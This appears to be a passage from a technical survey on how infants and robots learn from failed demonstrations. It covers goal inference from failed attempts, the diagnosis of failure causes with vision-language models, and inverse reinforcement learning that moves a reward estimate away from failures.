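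A second experiment used only the dumbbell, with sixty new children. Half saw a person's hands slip off it, and half saw mechanical pincers make closely matched movements. After watching the person, 60% of the children pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% after watching the pincers. Meltzoff concluded that children of this age understand people, but not devices, in terms of goals.

The 10% is lower than the rates in the first experiment's control groups, where 2 of 10 children pulled the dumbbell apart with no demonstration and 4 of 10 did so after the adult had pushed its ends inward. The pincers may have discouraged some children from pulling, although the control groups are too small to be sure. If they did, the 50-point gap overstates how much the children gained from seeing a person try.

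The adult was also only pretending to fail, so the children inferred the goal he was acting out rather than his real one.

### What the objects suggest

*Re-enacting intended acts* (Bellagamba and Tomasello, 1999) repeated the study with 12- and 18-month-olds. The 18-month-olds completed 72% of the acts after failed attempts and 84% after full demonstrations, but the 12-month-olds seldom completed an act they had seen fail. Children of both ages reproduced an act more often after seeing the action and its result than after seeing the result alone.

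The main rival explanation is that a failed attempt draws attention to an object's *affordances*, the actions it lends itself to, without the child inferring any intention. For example, seeing a loop brought close to a prong might be enough to suggest hanging it there. *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"* (Huang, Heyes and Charman, 2002) tested this idea with replicas of the five objects and two new conditions. In the first, the child saw the objects at the start and in their finished state, but a screen hid everything in between. (For the box, the child only heard the buzzer.) In the second, the experimenter held the relevant parts about a centimeter apart for ten seconds and put them back. The dumbbell had no separate parts to bring together, so the experimenter just held it still.

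| What the child saw | Meltzoff, 18 months | Huang and colleagues, 19 months | Huang and colleagues, 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| Start and finished state only | – | 48% | 39% |
| Parts held close together | – | – | 48% |
| Unrelated handling | 20% | 25% | – |

Children who saw the failed attempts did no better than those in the new conditions. Huang and colleagues also recorded the first thing each child did. In the older group, this was the target act in 60% of trials after full demonstrations but only 32% after failed attempts. The researchers ask why children who had understood the adult's goal wouldn't carry it out straight away. They suggest that the children explored the objects and discovered the act along the way.

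One reply is that a child can know what someone wanted without knowing how to do it. The full demonstration showed both the goal and the method, so a child could show a delay after a failed attempt and still have understood the goal.

The comparison with the screen condition has a different weakness, because children in that condition saw the finished state. If children complete as many acts after seeing failed attempts as after seeing the result, the failed attempts may have conveyed the result quite well. The comparison with children who saw the parts held close together is a better test, since those children saw neither a result nor a failure. But an adult who holds a loop in front of a prong for ten seconds might still seem about to hang it up. Huang and colleagues foresaw this problem and showed each arrangement only once.

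Each group also had only ten children. From the spread that Huang and colleagues report, I calculate a 95% interval of about −19 to +31 points for the 6-point advantage of failed attempts over the screen condition. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the two conditions work equally well.

A better way to separate the accounts is to look at acts that the objects don't suggest, such as pushing the ends of a dumbbell inward. Children would complete an adult's failed acts whether they copied what the adult seemed to mean or did what the objects suggested, but only in the first case would they also copy these arbitrary acts. Nine of the ten children in Meltzoff's handling group copied at least one arbitrary act, and on average they copied 2.6 of the five. Huang and colleagues found that children completed the failed acts but copied only about 10% of the arbitrary ones, so the two laboratories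 disagree on the result that matters most for choosing between the accounts.

Another approach is to vary the apparent intention while keeping the movement the same, which the pincers did imperfectly. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) used words instead, and reported that infants of 14 to 18 months copied intended acts more often than accidental ones. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* describes a version of the task in which the experimenter flaps the lid of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!" A child who copies only the button press may just prefer buttons to lids. Swapping the two words for half of the children would rule out that explanation.

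Later studies don't settle the matter. In *Re-enactment of intended acts from a video presentation*, Pace found that 18- and 24-month-olds seldom completed failed acts they had watched on video, though those who shared more attention with the experimenter while watching did better. The video showed the relevant movements, so seeing them wasn't enough, but watching a video also differs from watching a live demonstration in many other ways. *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children* reports that children with and without autism were equally good at finishing an experimenter's failed acts, and concludes that the autistic children could infer intentions. Huang and colleagues had already argued that such a result could also come from what children know about objects.

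A learner can combine both explanations using Bayes' rule. Knowledge of objects supplies the prior P(*g*) over what a person might want to do with a loop and a prong. The person's movements then determine which of these goals is most likely.

### A robot that avoids its teacher's mistakes

Robots can also use failures without representing the goal. Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Donut as I do*, proposed methods for deliberately avoiding a person's mistakes, which they developed further in *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012). They assume that a failed attempt is close to a successful one, and that differences between attempts show where the person was unsure.

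A person first guides the robot's arm through a few failed attempts while the robot records the arm's position and velocity at every moment. The program fits a mixture of Gaussians to these pairs, using a statistical criterion that penalizes extra Gaussians to choose how many to include. For any current position, the mixture gives a distribution over velocities. If the demonstrations had succeeded, the robot could move at the average velocity, but averaging failed attempts may produce another failure.

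The method therefore replaces each bell curve with a "donut", a wide bell curve counted twice minus a narrower one with the same center μ:

$$D(x) = 2\,N\!\left(x \mid \mu, \tfrac{\sigma^2}{r_\alpha^2}\right) - N\!\left(x \mid \mu, \tfrac{\sigma^2}{r_\beta^2}\right), \qquad r_\alpha < r_\beta .$$

Here σ² is the variance of the original curve, and the two *r* values set the widths. An exploration parameter controls them:

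$$\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + \lVert V \rVert},$$

where V is the overall variance of the velocities at that position. If the attempts agree, ε is near 0 and the donut resembles an ordinary bell curve. If they differ widely, ε approaches 1, the density at the center falls to zero, and the peaks move outward. The robot searches for the most probable velocity and moves with it, then repeats this at the next position. If the trial fails, its data go into the model and the robot tries again.

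For example, suppose the robot has to flip a block onto its end. The right speed is 2, and the person's two attempts had speeds around 1 and 3, each with a spread of 0.5. If the program fits one curve to each attempt, the inner sides of the two donuts add up, and the most probable speed is exactly 2. If it fits a single curve to both, the center of the donut falls on 2 and the peaks are at about 0.8 and 3.2, so the robot avoids the right speed and favors speeds slightly further from it than the person's attempts. (These numbers assume that a donut's peaks can move at most three standard deviations from its center.) The donut lowers the probability of whatever lies at the center of a fitted curve, whether or not the person did it.

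The approach still worked on the block and basket tasks mentioned earlier, starting from two failed attempts at each. The robot received no scores and stopped only when it succeeded. It had to give the block enough momentum to stand up without toppling over, which took 4.2 trials on average over ten sets of demonstrations. Getting the ball into the basket took an average of 6.7 trials over three sets. When the experimenters added a reward, the donut method needed 4.3 trials for the block and 7.7 for the basket, compared with 4.6 and 11.0 for PoWER, an existing method that averages earlier attempts, weighted by reward, and adds random noise. The donut method's results also varied much less.

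Grollman and Billard's 2012 method doesn't include sorting failures by hand into overshoots and undershoots, which was mentioned earlier as a requirement of their technique. They state that in the basic experiments the robot gets no information beyond the failed demonstrations, not even comparisons between them. The reward they added to the block task comes closest to sorting, since it uses one formula when the block falls back and another when it topples over.

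Hertel and Ahmadzadeh (2021), in *Learning from Successful and Failed Demonstrations via Optimization*, criticize the method on other grounds. They point out that failures aren't always close attempts and that a model built on velocities can produce very fast movements. Their own method treats failed demonstrations as paths to stay away from. Given only failures and fixed points that the path had to pass through, it avoided the failures but couldn't reproduce the shape of the intended movement. A learner that treats a failure only as something to avoid loses the information about where the person was trying to go.

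Grollman and Billard had more trouble with tasks that have several parameters. They replaced the separate donuts with one broad bell curve with a hole at each failed attempt, and tested several versions in a simulated game of minigolf and an abstract search task. The best method overall had no holes and searched near the person's last attempt. In a hard version with a single correct answer, holes sometimes greatly increased the number of trials needed. Starting from one person's failures, the plain bell curve needed about 13,000 trials and the version with fixed holes about 274,000. With another person's failures, they needed 60 and 59. A hole removes only a little of a large space, whereas the last attempt indicates where to search. *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, which applied the version with holes to ping-pong, found that starting from human failures led to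 faster learning than a random strategy, especially with more parameters.

### A plan with a missing key

The donut method needs failed attempts that land near the goal in the space of movements. But a person can also fail because of a bad plan, and may then make every movement as intended and still end up far from the goal.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people as planners with limited foresight. The modeled agent searches for a plan for a limited time, carries out part of it, and plans again. The observing program keeps many hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As it observes new actions, it extends the plans and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted those actions. In the paper's experiments, this method inferred goals more accurately than versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement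 learning, including from runs with failures and backtracking.

An example shows why it matters where a model places the error. A visitor wants either a blue box or a red box, with equal probability. The blue box is just inside door 1, and the red box is further in, behind door 2. Each door uses up one key, and two keys lie in different places near the entrance. The visitor takes one key, walks three steps to door 1, opens it, walks two steps past the blue box to door 2, and gets stuck there without a second key, having picked up neither box.

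Suppose first that the learner's model allows only slips. At each step the visitor makes the best move with probability 0.9 and this particular wrong move with probability 0.1. For someone who wants the blue box, the three steps to door 1 are right and the two steps past the box are wrong, so the path has probability 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0073. For someone who wants the red box, all five steps are wrong, because the best move is always to get the second key. The path then has probability 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, so the probability that the visitor wants the red box falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

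Now suppose that, with probability 0.2, a visitor who wants the red box overlooks door 2 when planning and doesn't notice it until they reach it. All five steps then follow the plan, so the probability of overlooking the door and taking these steps is 0.2 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.118. Visitors who want the red box and notice the door when planning add almost nothing to this. The failed plan raises the probability of red, the right goal, from 50% to 0.118 / (0.118 + 0.0073), or about 94%, because one oversight explains all five steps.

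In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) add two sources of error. People may carry out an action wrongly, or confuse their goal with a similar one. In tests with a grid puzzle and a block-stacking task, this model explained people's guesses about goals better than the alternatives.

If the model allows for too many oversights, almost any run fits almost any goal, so a failure no longer helps identify the intended one. The 94% also depends on the assumed 20% chance of overlooking a door, which someone would have to estimate from runs where the goal is known.

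### When every attempt misses on the same side

Meltzoff's adult missed the button to the left, to the right and above, so the misses surrounded it. If every miss had been to the left, their average would have pointed to an empty part of the box. Write the position of attempt *i* as

$$x_i = g + b + e_i ,$$

where *b* is a constant bias and *e* is random scatter. More attempts average out the scatter, but they only ever reveal the sum *g* + *b*. If the learner thinks the bias has a standard deviation of 2 cm and the scatter 1 cm, its uncertainty about the goal is 2.24 cm after one attempt, 2.08 after three and just over 2 after a hundred. A learner that assumes there is no bias would report an uncertainty of 0.1 cm after a hundred attempts and be confident about the wrong place.

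Knowing the objects helps if the box has only one button. But suppose a second button is 5 cm to the left of the intended one, and three attempts all land 3 cm to the left of the intended button. They are closer to the wrong button. If the learner makes no allowance for bias, the odds are about 1,800 to 1 in favor of the wrong button. With the 2 cm allowance, they are 1.8 to 1, so the learner still favors the wrong button but has good reason to ask which one was intended.

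The donut method does worse here because it assumes that the parts on which all the failed attempts agree are probably correct, as *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* states explicitly. Suppose both attempts to flip the block were too weak, with speeds of 1.0 and 1.2 when 2 is needed. The variance is 0.01, so ε is about 0.01, and the peaks of the donut are at roughly 1.09 and 1.11, so the robot repeats the mistake. Each new failure near 1.1 lowers the variance, which reduces exploration further.

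The order of the attempts can reveal a shared bias if the person is correcting for it. The trend in misses of 4, 3 and then 2 cm to the left suggests a target further to the right, although their average doesn't. This fits the minigolf result, where the last attempt was the best guide. If the attempts don't improve, the learner needs information from outside the demonstrations. Grollman and Billard suggest that an observer could grade the robot's own trials as "better", "worse" or "no change". For the weak flips, someone could also say that both attempts undershot. The method doesn't require that label, but here it would indicate which way to adjust.

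## Why a demonstration failed

A learner that has identified cell 10 as the operator's goal still has to work out what to do differently. If the operator made a mistake at the controls, the learner should follow the same route without the mistake. If the route couldn't have worked, the learner needs to find another one. If the route worked but broke a rule, the learner needs to learn the rule.

### Slip, plan, rule or world

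An attempt has a goal, a plan for reaching it, and actions that carry out the plan. Suppose a recording shows the robot taking five steps forward and ends as it enters the pit at cell 5. A supervisor has marked the recording "bad".

*Poor execution* means the plan would have reached the goal without breaking a rule, but the actions departed from the plan. For example, the operator meant to step sideways at cell 4 but pressed forward. The learner should keep both the goal and the plan.

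*Wrong strategy* means the actions followed the plan, but the plan couldn't succeed. Perhaps the operator meant to cross the pit, but the battery was too low for the robot to climb out. The learner should keep the goal and change the plan.

A *violated constraint* means that the plan could succeed and the actions followed it, but the plan included something forbidden. The robot had a full battery and the operator was driving it across the pit on purpose, although robots are not allowed in the pit. The learner should keep the goal and add a constraint against entering the pit.

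Finally, the *environment* may be at fault. Perhaps the pit normally has a cover that had come loose, so driving straight on was the right choice. The mark can also be wrong, for instance if a faulty sensor reports falls that never happened. In either case, someone should repair the cover or the sensor, and the learner does not need to change its behavior.

Whether a failure calls for better execution or a new plan also depends on who carries out the plan. Suppose a short route has three tight turns, and the operator gets each one right 80% of the time. The route then works about half the time. A longer route with twelve easy steps, each 99% reliable, works 89% of the time. Every failure on the short route is a slip, but changing the route helps more than practicing it. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (Pan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a correct diagnosis is useless to a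 robot if its controller can't carry out the recovery.

Several things can also go wrong in one run. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) classifies each failed run by the earliest error that led to the failure, so a misplaced grasp followed by a drifting arm counts as a grasping failure. A learner may still have to fix both problems.

### What a second failure adds

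If we leave the environment aside, the learner assigns a probability of 0.5 to poor execution, 0.3 to wrong strategy and 0.2 to a violated constraint before it gets further evidence. On the next run, the operator drives into the pit again.

A random slip seldom recurs at the same spot, so the repeat has a likelihood of 0.2 under poor execution. An operator who chose the route would probably choose it again, so the likelihood is 0.9 under each of the other causes. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.10, 0.27 and 0.18, and dividing by their total of 0.55 gives the second row of the table.

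| What the learner knows | Poor execution | Wrong strategy | Violated constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run marked "bad" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| The same failure happened again | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| The robot completed the task, but the supervisor still marked it "bad" | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

The repeat makes a slip less likely but leaves the odds between an unworkable plan and a broken rule at 3 to 2. The learner then finds out that the robot climbed out of the pit and reached cell 10. A run marked "bad" would rarely complete the task if the cause was a slip or an unworkable plan (0.05 each), but it usually would if the cause was a broken rule (0.9), so the probability of a broken rule rises to about 0.90.

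These conclusions depend on how likely a slip is to recur compared with a deliberate choice. If the joystick sticks at cell 4, the two are equally likely to recur, so the learner can't tell from a repeat which one occurred. The same problem arises when every attempt misses on the same side.

The 0.90 also depends on leaving out the environment. Suppose the learner gives a faulty sensor a prior of 0.1 and scales the other priors down to make room. A sensor that wrongly reports a fault will probably do so again, even when the task is complete, so both likelihoods are 0.9. The probability of a violated constraint then falls to 0.60, and the probability of a faulty sensor is 0.33. The learner should have someone check the sensor before giving up the route.

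A prior of 0.1 may even be too low. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) examines every failure of a robot-control system called AMP1 on a benchmark of 120 tasks, with ten trials per task. AMP1 failed 173 of 1,200 trials when running on the AI model Gemini 4 Argon, and the researchers attributed 121 of those failures to the benchmark. With another model, Opus 5.5, they attributed 135 of 206 failures to it. They were judging their own system, which gave them a reason to blame the benchmark, but they did compare each final scene with the benchmark's programmed check.

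The 121 failures caused by benchmark faults also came from only 25 tasks, so repeated failure on the same task was no sign that AMP1 had chosen badly. A learner that treated all 173 runs as negative demonstrations could have learned to avoid a good deal of acceptable behavior. This problem grows as a robot improves, because benchmark faults make up a larger share of its failures. The faults spoiled about 10% of AMP1's trials. If a much weaker robot failed 40% of the remaining trials, the same faults would account for only about a fifth of its failures.

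### Why "bad" doesn't identify the cause

The case against relying on a bare label rests on four premises:

1. The learner receives a recording and the mark "bad", and nothing else.
2. Different causes can produce the same recording.
3. The supervisor would mark the recording "bad" whichever cause lay behind it.
4. Different causes call for different changes.

It follows that the learner can't tell which change to make. For a cause *c* and a recording τ, Bayes' rule gives

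$$P(c \mid \tau, \text{bad}) \;\propto\; P(\text{bad} \mid \tau, c)\,P(\tau \mid c)\,P(c).$$

The first factor is the same for every cause by premise 3, so it cancels. If all the causes are equally likely to produce the recording, the second factor cancels too, and the learner is left with the probabilities it started with.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, made training data from recordings of successful robot runs by changing the written instruction and leaving the images alone. The same recording was a success under the original instruction and a failure under the new one, so no one could tell the two apart from the robot's movements alone.

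Premise 2 is often too strong. If a robot swerves just before the pit, the cause was probably a slip, since an operator who planned to cross would drive straight in. The learner can then use the recording to judge which cause is more likely, even though the mark doesn't distinguish them. Premise 3 fails if the supervisor marks only some kinds of failure. A learner that knows a safety officer marks rule violations and ignores clumsy driving can identify the cause from the officer's "bad" alone.

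Premise 4 can fail as well. In the original corridor, a learner that no longer goes forward at cell 4 will be fine whether the operator slipped, planned badly or broke a rule. The cause matters once something changes. If the ledge closes, a robot with a full battery may cross the pit unless a rule forbids it. If the problem was a loose cover that someone has since fixed, avoiding the straight route adds two steps to every trip. A bare label is therefore much more useful when the learner will face the same situation again than when it has to generalize.

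### Is it me or the toy?

Repeated attempts are more informative when different people try the same action on different objects. In *16-month-olds rationally infer causes of failed actions* (2011), Gweon and Schulz tested whether infants could use such a pattern to explain their own failures.

Each infant sat next to a parent and watched an experimenter press a button that made a green toy play music. The experimenter then placed a red toy on a cloth that the infant could pull closer, and handed the infant either the green toy or a yellow one. The toys differed only in color. The toy the infant was handed never worked, and the infant could either give it to the parent or pull the cloth to get the red toy.

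Infants with the green toy had just seen it work for someone else, which suggested that they were doing something wrong. Nine of these 14 infants turned to the parent. In the other group, both the person and the toy had changed, and the toy was the more plausible cause of the failure. Only 3 of these 14 infants turned to the parent, while the other 11 went for the red toy.

But perhaps infants who already had the experimenter's toy simply had less interest in a new one. They might also have thought that the green toy was broken and wanted the parent to repair it. In a second experiment, all the infants therefore received the green toy, and only the earlier pattern of success and failure varied:

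- When the toy had worked twice for one experimenter and failed twice for another, 13 of 19 infants turned to the parent first.
- When it had worked twice and failed twice for the same experimenter, 6 of 19 did.
- When it had worked once and failed once for each of two experimenters, 5 of 17 did.

Infants turned to the parent less often when the toy itself was unreliable, whereas they should have done so more often if they wanted a repair. Pooling the two conditions with the unreliable toy gives a difference of 38 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 12 to 64. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

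These infants distinguished a problem with themselves from a problem with the toy, but they didn't have to know whether they were pressing too weakly or in the wrong place, since a parent could help with either. Children a year or so older may also distinguish a wrong strategy from a broken object. *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* describes a study in which two- and three-year-olds learned that three toys each had a yellow button for music and a red one that did nothing, except that one toy was broken. An adult who didn't know this pressed a button, got no music and asked for help. The adult needed to try the yellow button if they had pressed the red one, but needed another toy if they had already pressed yellow. The review concludes that toddlers readily use such knowledge when they decide how to help.

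Robot datasets often lack the variation that made the infants' inference possible. If operator A always uses robot 1 and operator B always uses robot 2, we can't tell whether the operator or the robot caused A's failures, however many we record. A few runs with the robots swapped could show which is at fault.

### Asking for a reason or a correction

A demonstrator can also say what went wrong. In the experiment mentioned earlier from Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello's *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, 20 infants imitated almost twice as many of the actions that an adult had marked with "There!" as of those marked with "Woops!" The actions led to interesting results, so the infants couldn't tell from the results alone which ones the adult had meant. "Woops!" is more specific than "bad" because it signals poor execution.

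A robot's recorded plan can take the place of a spoken reason. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) gives an AI model the robot's action plan and camera images, because the plan helps the model distinguish planning errors from execution errors when the images are the same. If the plan for the corridor is to step sideways at cell 4 but the robot goes forward, a wrong strategy no longer explains the failure well.

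A corrected version of the run also helps show why it failed. If the correction keeps the route and changes only one button press, the operator probably slipped. If it takes a new route, the old plan was unsuitable or forbidden. To tell which, the learner needs to know whether the original route could have reached the goal. Pan and colleagues use corrections like these as training data. They copy a simulator's state just before a step in a successful run, change one thing, such as the height of the grasp, and replay the step. Another program run then recovers from the resulting failure. Since only one thing changed, the cause of the failure is known, as with Winston's near misses.

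### Explaining failures in words

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023), an early work with large language models, turned a robot's camera images, sounds and internal readings into a written log and gave it to GPT-4. The program checks whether the robot achieved each subgoal and, if it missed one, searches the earlier part of the log for the reason. In one run, the robot arrived at the stove without its pot, and GPT-4 traced the problem to the pot falling eight seconds earlier. If the robot achieved every subgoal but not the task, the program looks for an error in the plan, such as putting the pot on one burner and lighting another.

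This procedure distinguishes failures of execution from failures of strategy quite well, but it can miss a violated constraint. A robot that drives through the pit and reaches cell 10 has achieved its subgoals and completed the task, so neither kind of analysis begins unless the goal includes the rule against entering the pit.

On 100 simulated failures, human evaluators accepted 88.4% of the explanations for execution failures and 84.2% of those for planning failures. A language model's plans to recover from the failure succeeded in 79.1% of execution failures and 80.7% of planning failures when it was given the explanation, compared with 41.9% and 56.1% without it. The simulator gave the program an exact list of the objects present. On 30 real-world failures, where the program had to recognize the objects itself, the explanations were correct for 68.8% of execution failures and 78.6% of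 planning failures.

In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) instead trained a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, on about 49,000 examples of simulated failures. The failures fell into seven categories: the gripper fails to close, the object slips, the position is off, the angle is off, a rotation is missing, the actions are in the wrong order, or the robot handles the wrong object. Most of these are execution errors, and none is a broken safety rule. The model correctly distinguished success from failure in 64.3% of real-world cases, compared with 55.4% for GPT-4o. When three robot systems used its feedback, their success rates averaged 21.4 percentage points higher than with GPT-4 models. This compares feedback from different models, so it doesn't show how much an explanation adds to simply reporting that an attempt failed.

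Guardian, the model that Pacaud and colleagues trained on altered recordings, covers planning errors in more detail, including missing, contradictory and wrongly ordered steps. On the same real-world dataset, RoboFail, it distinguished success from failure in 86% of execution cases but only 70% of planning cases. In simulated tasks, a robot system succeeded 45% of the time alone and 54% with Guardian checking for failures and allowing up to three retries. With a version of Guardian trained to answer without writing out its reasoning, the system succeeded 51% of the time. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from detecting failures and trying again.

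A poor diagnosis can be worse than none. Pacaud and colleagues tested Guardian, a vision-language model trained on failures, as a checker for a real robot. In ordinary trials, the system succeeded 34 times out of 60 without a checker, 28 with the same model before that training, and 44 with Guardian. When people moved or swapped objects during the task, even the earlier version helped, raising successes from 9 to 25 out of 60, and Guardian raised them to 38.

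Noticing a failure is much easier than explaining it. In *ProTracer*, Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) scored noticing and explaining separately, on short recordings averaging 12 seconds and long ones averaging 54 seconds. Their method adds a written account of the gripper's and arm's movements to the camera images.

| System and recordings | Noticing failure | Naming its type | Explaining it | Saying how to avoid it |
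|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short | 95.8 | 49.5 | 54.3 | 41.3 |
| ProTracer, short | 99.3 | 72.9 | 69.4 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long | 67.0 | 38.6 | 35.5 | 31.2 |
| ProTracer, long | 87.0 | 57.9 | 49.2 | 40.1 |

The last column matters most for a learner, and both systems score lowest there. Some errors in naming the type may only reflect how people defined the categories. For example, ProTracer stored a lesson from its mistakes that dropping an object on the way counts as a "closing error", not "wrong placement".

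Pan and colleagues tested more directly whether stating the cause of a failure helps. In simulated household tasks, they kept the model, images and available actions the same and changed only the feedback after a failure. Repeating that the attempt had failed helped little. Stating the cause raised the success rates of three models, which had started at 20% to 22%, by 4 to 7 percentage points. This is good evidence that giving a reason helps more than just labeling an attempt a failure, although most attempts still failed.

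The researchers then trained their own model, Embodied-Corrector, to diagnose failures and plan recoveries. When a fixed version of GPT-5.5 used its output to write the robot's code, the success rate was on average 13.9 percentage points higher than with output from the same model before training. That gain reflects the combined effect of the diagnosis and detailed recovery instructions. The researchers had discarded training failures whose cause wasn't visible in the recording.

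Other work has moved from simulation to real robots. In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) assembled 5,202 real-world recordings with questions and answers about what went wrong, and used a model trained on them to help a robot recover. *FailSafe* (2025) describes a model that checks on a robot every ten steps and supplies a corrective action if it detects a failure. *CARE* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that a rebuilt version of FailSafe raised a two-armed robot's average success from 30.8% without correction to 36.3%, compared with 50.0% for CARE. FailSafe's improvement was modest, though a rival's reproduction may not show a system at its best.

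A system's explanation of its own failure needs particular caution. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) reports 1,400 failures in 1,800 robot trials run by AI models. In 287 of those failures, the model ended the trial because it wrongly judged the task complete. A model that hasn't detected its failure can't explain it, and the paper treats the models' accounts of their failures as hypotheses.

One way to test such a hypothesis is to act on it. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) has a model predict both the type of failure and a specific correction, which a physical robot then carries out. But a successful correction doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. If the robot slips at random on one attempt in five, trying again will work 80% of the time, even if the diagnosis was wrong. A fair test must therefore compare the correction with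 a plain retry.

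## Moving a reward estimate away from failures

A learner that can't diagnose a failure can still compare the features of failed and successful runs, then adjust its reward estimate so that its own behavior resembles the successful runs and differs from the failed ones. Shiarlis and colleagues proposed one such method in 2016, *inverse reinforcement learning from failure* (IRLF), which extends a method that uses only successes.

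### Matching the successes

*Maximum causal entropy* inverse reinforcement learning looks for a policy whose feature expectations equal μ_D, the average feature totals of the successful demonstrations. Many policies usually meet this condition, and the method picks the one whose actions are the most random. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced the principle in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Leaving out discounting, the causal entropy of a policy is

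$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the choice of actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the ordinary entropy of whole trajectories also counts randomness in the environment, so maximizing it would favor actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

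To find the policy, the method attaches a weight to the mismatch in each feature and works with

$$H(\pi) + w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_D\big).$$

For fixed weights, maximizing this is a planning problem with w·φ as the reward. The policy takes each action with probability exp(Q − V), where

$$Q(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} .$$

Q is the value of an action, and V is a smoothed version of the best Q available. Better actions are more likely, but mistakes remain possible. The learner then compares its policy with the demonstrations and changes the weights by a small step of size α:

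$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_D\big).$$

If the policy falls more often than the demonstrators did, the weight on falls goes down.

For example, suppose two equally long routes lead to the goal and one crosses a pit. If falls are the only feature, the policy falls with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which is 50% when *w* is 0. If one in ten of the "successful" runs includes a fall, *w* settles at about −2.2.

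### Pushing away from the failures

Let μ_F be the average feature totals of the failed runs. Shiarlis and colleagues considered requiring every feature to differ from μ_F by some minimum amount, but that constraint makes the problem hard to solve. IRLF instead gives the difference a name, *z* = μ(π) − μ_F, and maximizes

$$H(\pi) + \theta\cdot z - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

over the policy, θ and *z*, while still requiring μ(π) = μ_D. The vector θ rewards differences from the failures, and the constant λ keeps θ from growing too large. The learner calculates μ(π) twice, from the successes' starting states for the matching condition and from the failures' starting states for *z*.

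Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives *z* = λθ. The definition of *z* is a constraint, so it has its own weights w_F, and setting the derivative with respect to *z* to zero gives θ = w_F. Together these give

$$w_F = \frac{\mu(\pi) - \mu_F}{\lambda}.$$

In each round, the learner computes a policy using the reward weights w_D + w_F, adjusts w_D by a small step as before, and recalculates w_F from scratch.

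If the policy falls in 20% of runs, every failed run contains one fall, and λ is 0.5, then the failure weight on falls is (0.2 − 1) / 0.5 = −1.6. In the next round, each fall lowers the policy's reward by 1.6, in addition to any penalty from w_D.

A failed run is rarely wrong in every respect. If the policy and the failed runs reach the target about equally often, the failure weight on reaching the target is close to zero. Shiarlis and colleagues argue that the learner can therefore keep imitating the successful runs in the respects where the failed runs were fine.

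However, the formula enlarges the current difference between the policy and the failures, even when that difference is in the wrong direction. Suppose an untrained policy reaches the target in 50% of runs and the failures reach it in 90%. The failure weight on arrivals is then (0.5 − 0.9) / 0.5 = −0.8, so the learner is penalized for arriving. A similar problem occurs in the corridor if the failure is the run straight through the pit. That run takes 10 steps and the ledge takes 12, so a policy that follows the ledge gets a failure weight of (12 − 10) / 0.5 = +4 on steps, which rewards it for taking more steps. The matching condition has to cancel this reward through w_D.

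This is a good reason to introduce the failures slowly. IRLF starts with a large λ and multiplies it by a factor below 1 in every round until it reaches a floor. With λ at 50, the failure weight on falls in the first example would be −0.016 instead of −1.6. Osa and colleagues describe the procedure as finding good weights for the successes before turning to the failures. Shiarlis and colleagues give a different reason for it, which is that performance may oscillate because w_D changes in small steps while w_F can jump.

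### Why the updates can oscillate

Shiarlis and colleagues list convex optimization as one advantage of maximum-entropy methods in general. In a convex problem, a learner cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The search over reward weights is convex when all the demonstrations are successes, although Gleave and Toyer point out that the original problem over policies is not convex in general.

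IRLF doesn't keep this property. The analysis in the rest of this subsection isn't in the IRLF paper, but it follows from the paper's equations. For any given *z*, the best θ is *z*/λ. Substituting this removes both auxiliary variables and leaves

$$H(\pi) + \frac{\lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_F\rVert^2}{2\lambda}$$

to maximize, subject to matching the successes. A squared distance curves upward, so the sum can have several peaks. The paper also calls its formula for w_F a minimizing solution, but with the policy held fixed it is a maximum.

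Suppose a robot can pass a person on the left or the right, and half of the failed runs passed on the left. No successful run starts nearby, so the matching condition doesn't determine which side the robot takes. With λ = 0.2, the objective has two equally high peaks, where the robot passes on the left about 14% or 86% of the time. The failures contained no information about which side is better, but the learner strongly favors one because the objective rewards any departure from 50% as a difference from the failures. With λ above 0.25, the only peak is at 50%.

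The number 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no feature that occurs 50% of the time. For a single feature in a predictable environment, the objective has one peak if λ exceeds the feature's variance at every policy the learner might adopt. Near the solution, small steps in w_D and jumps in w_F also converge if λ exceeds the variance. If λ is slightly smaller, the objective loses concavity, and the two weights overcorrect for each other and swing ever more widely.

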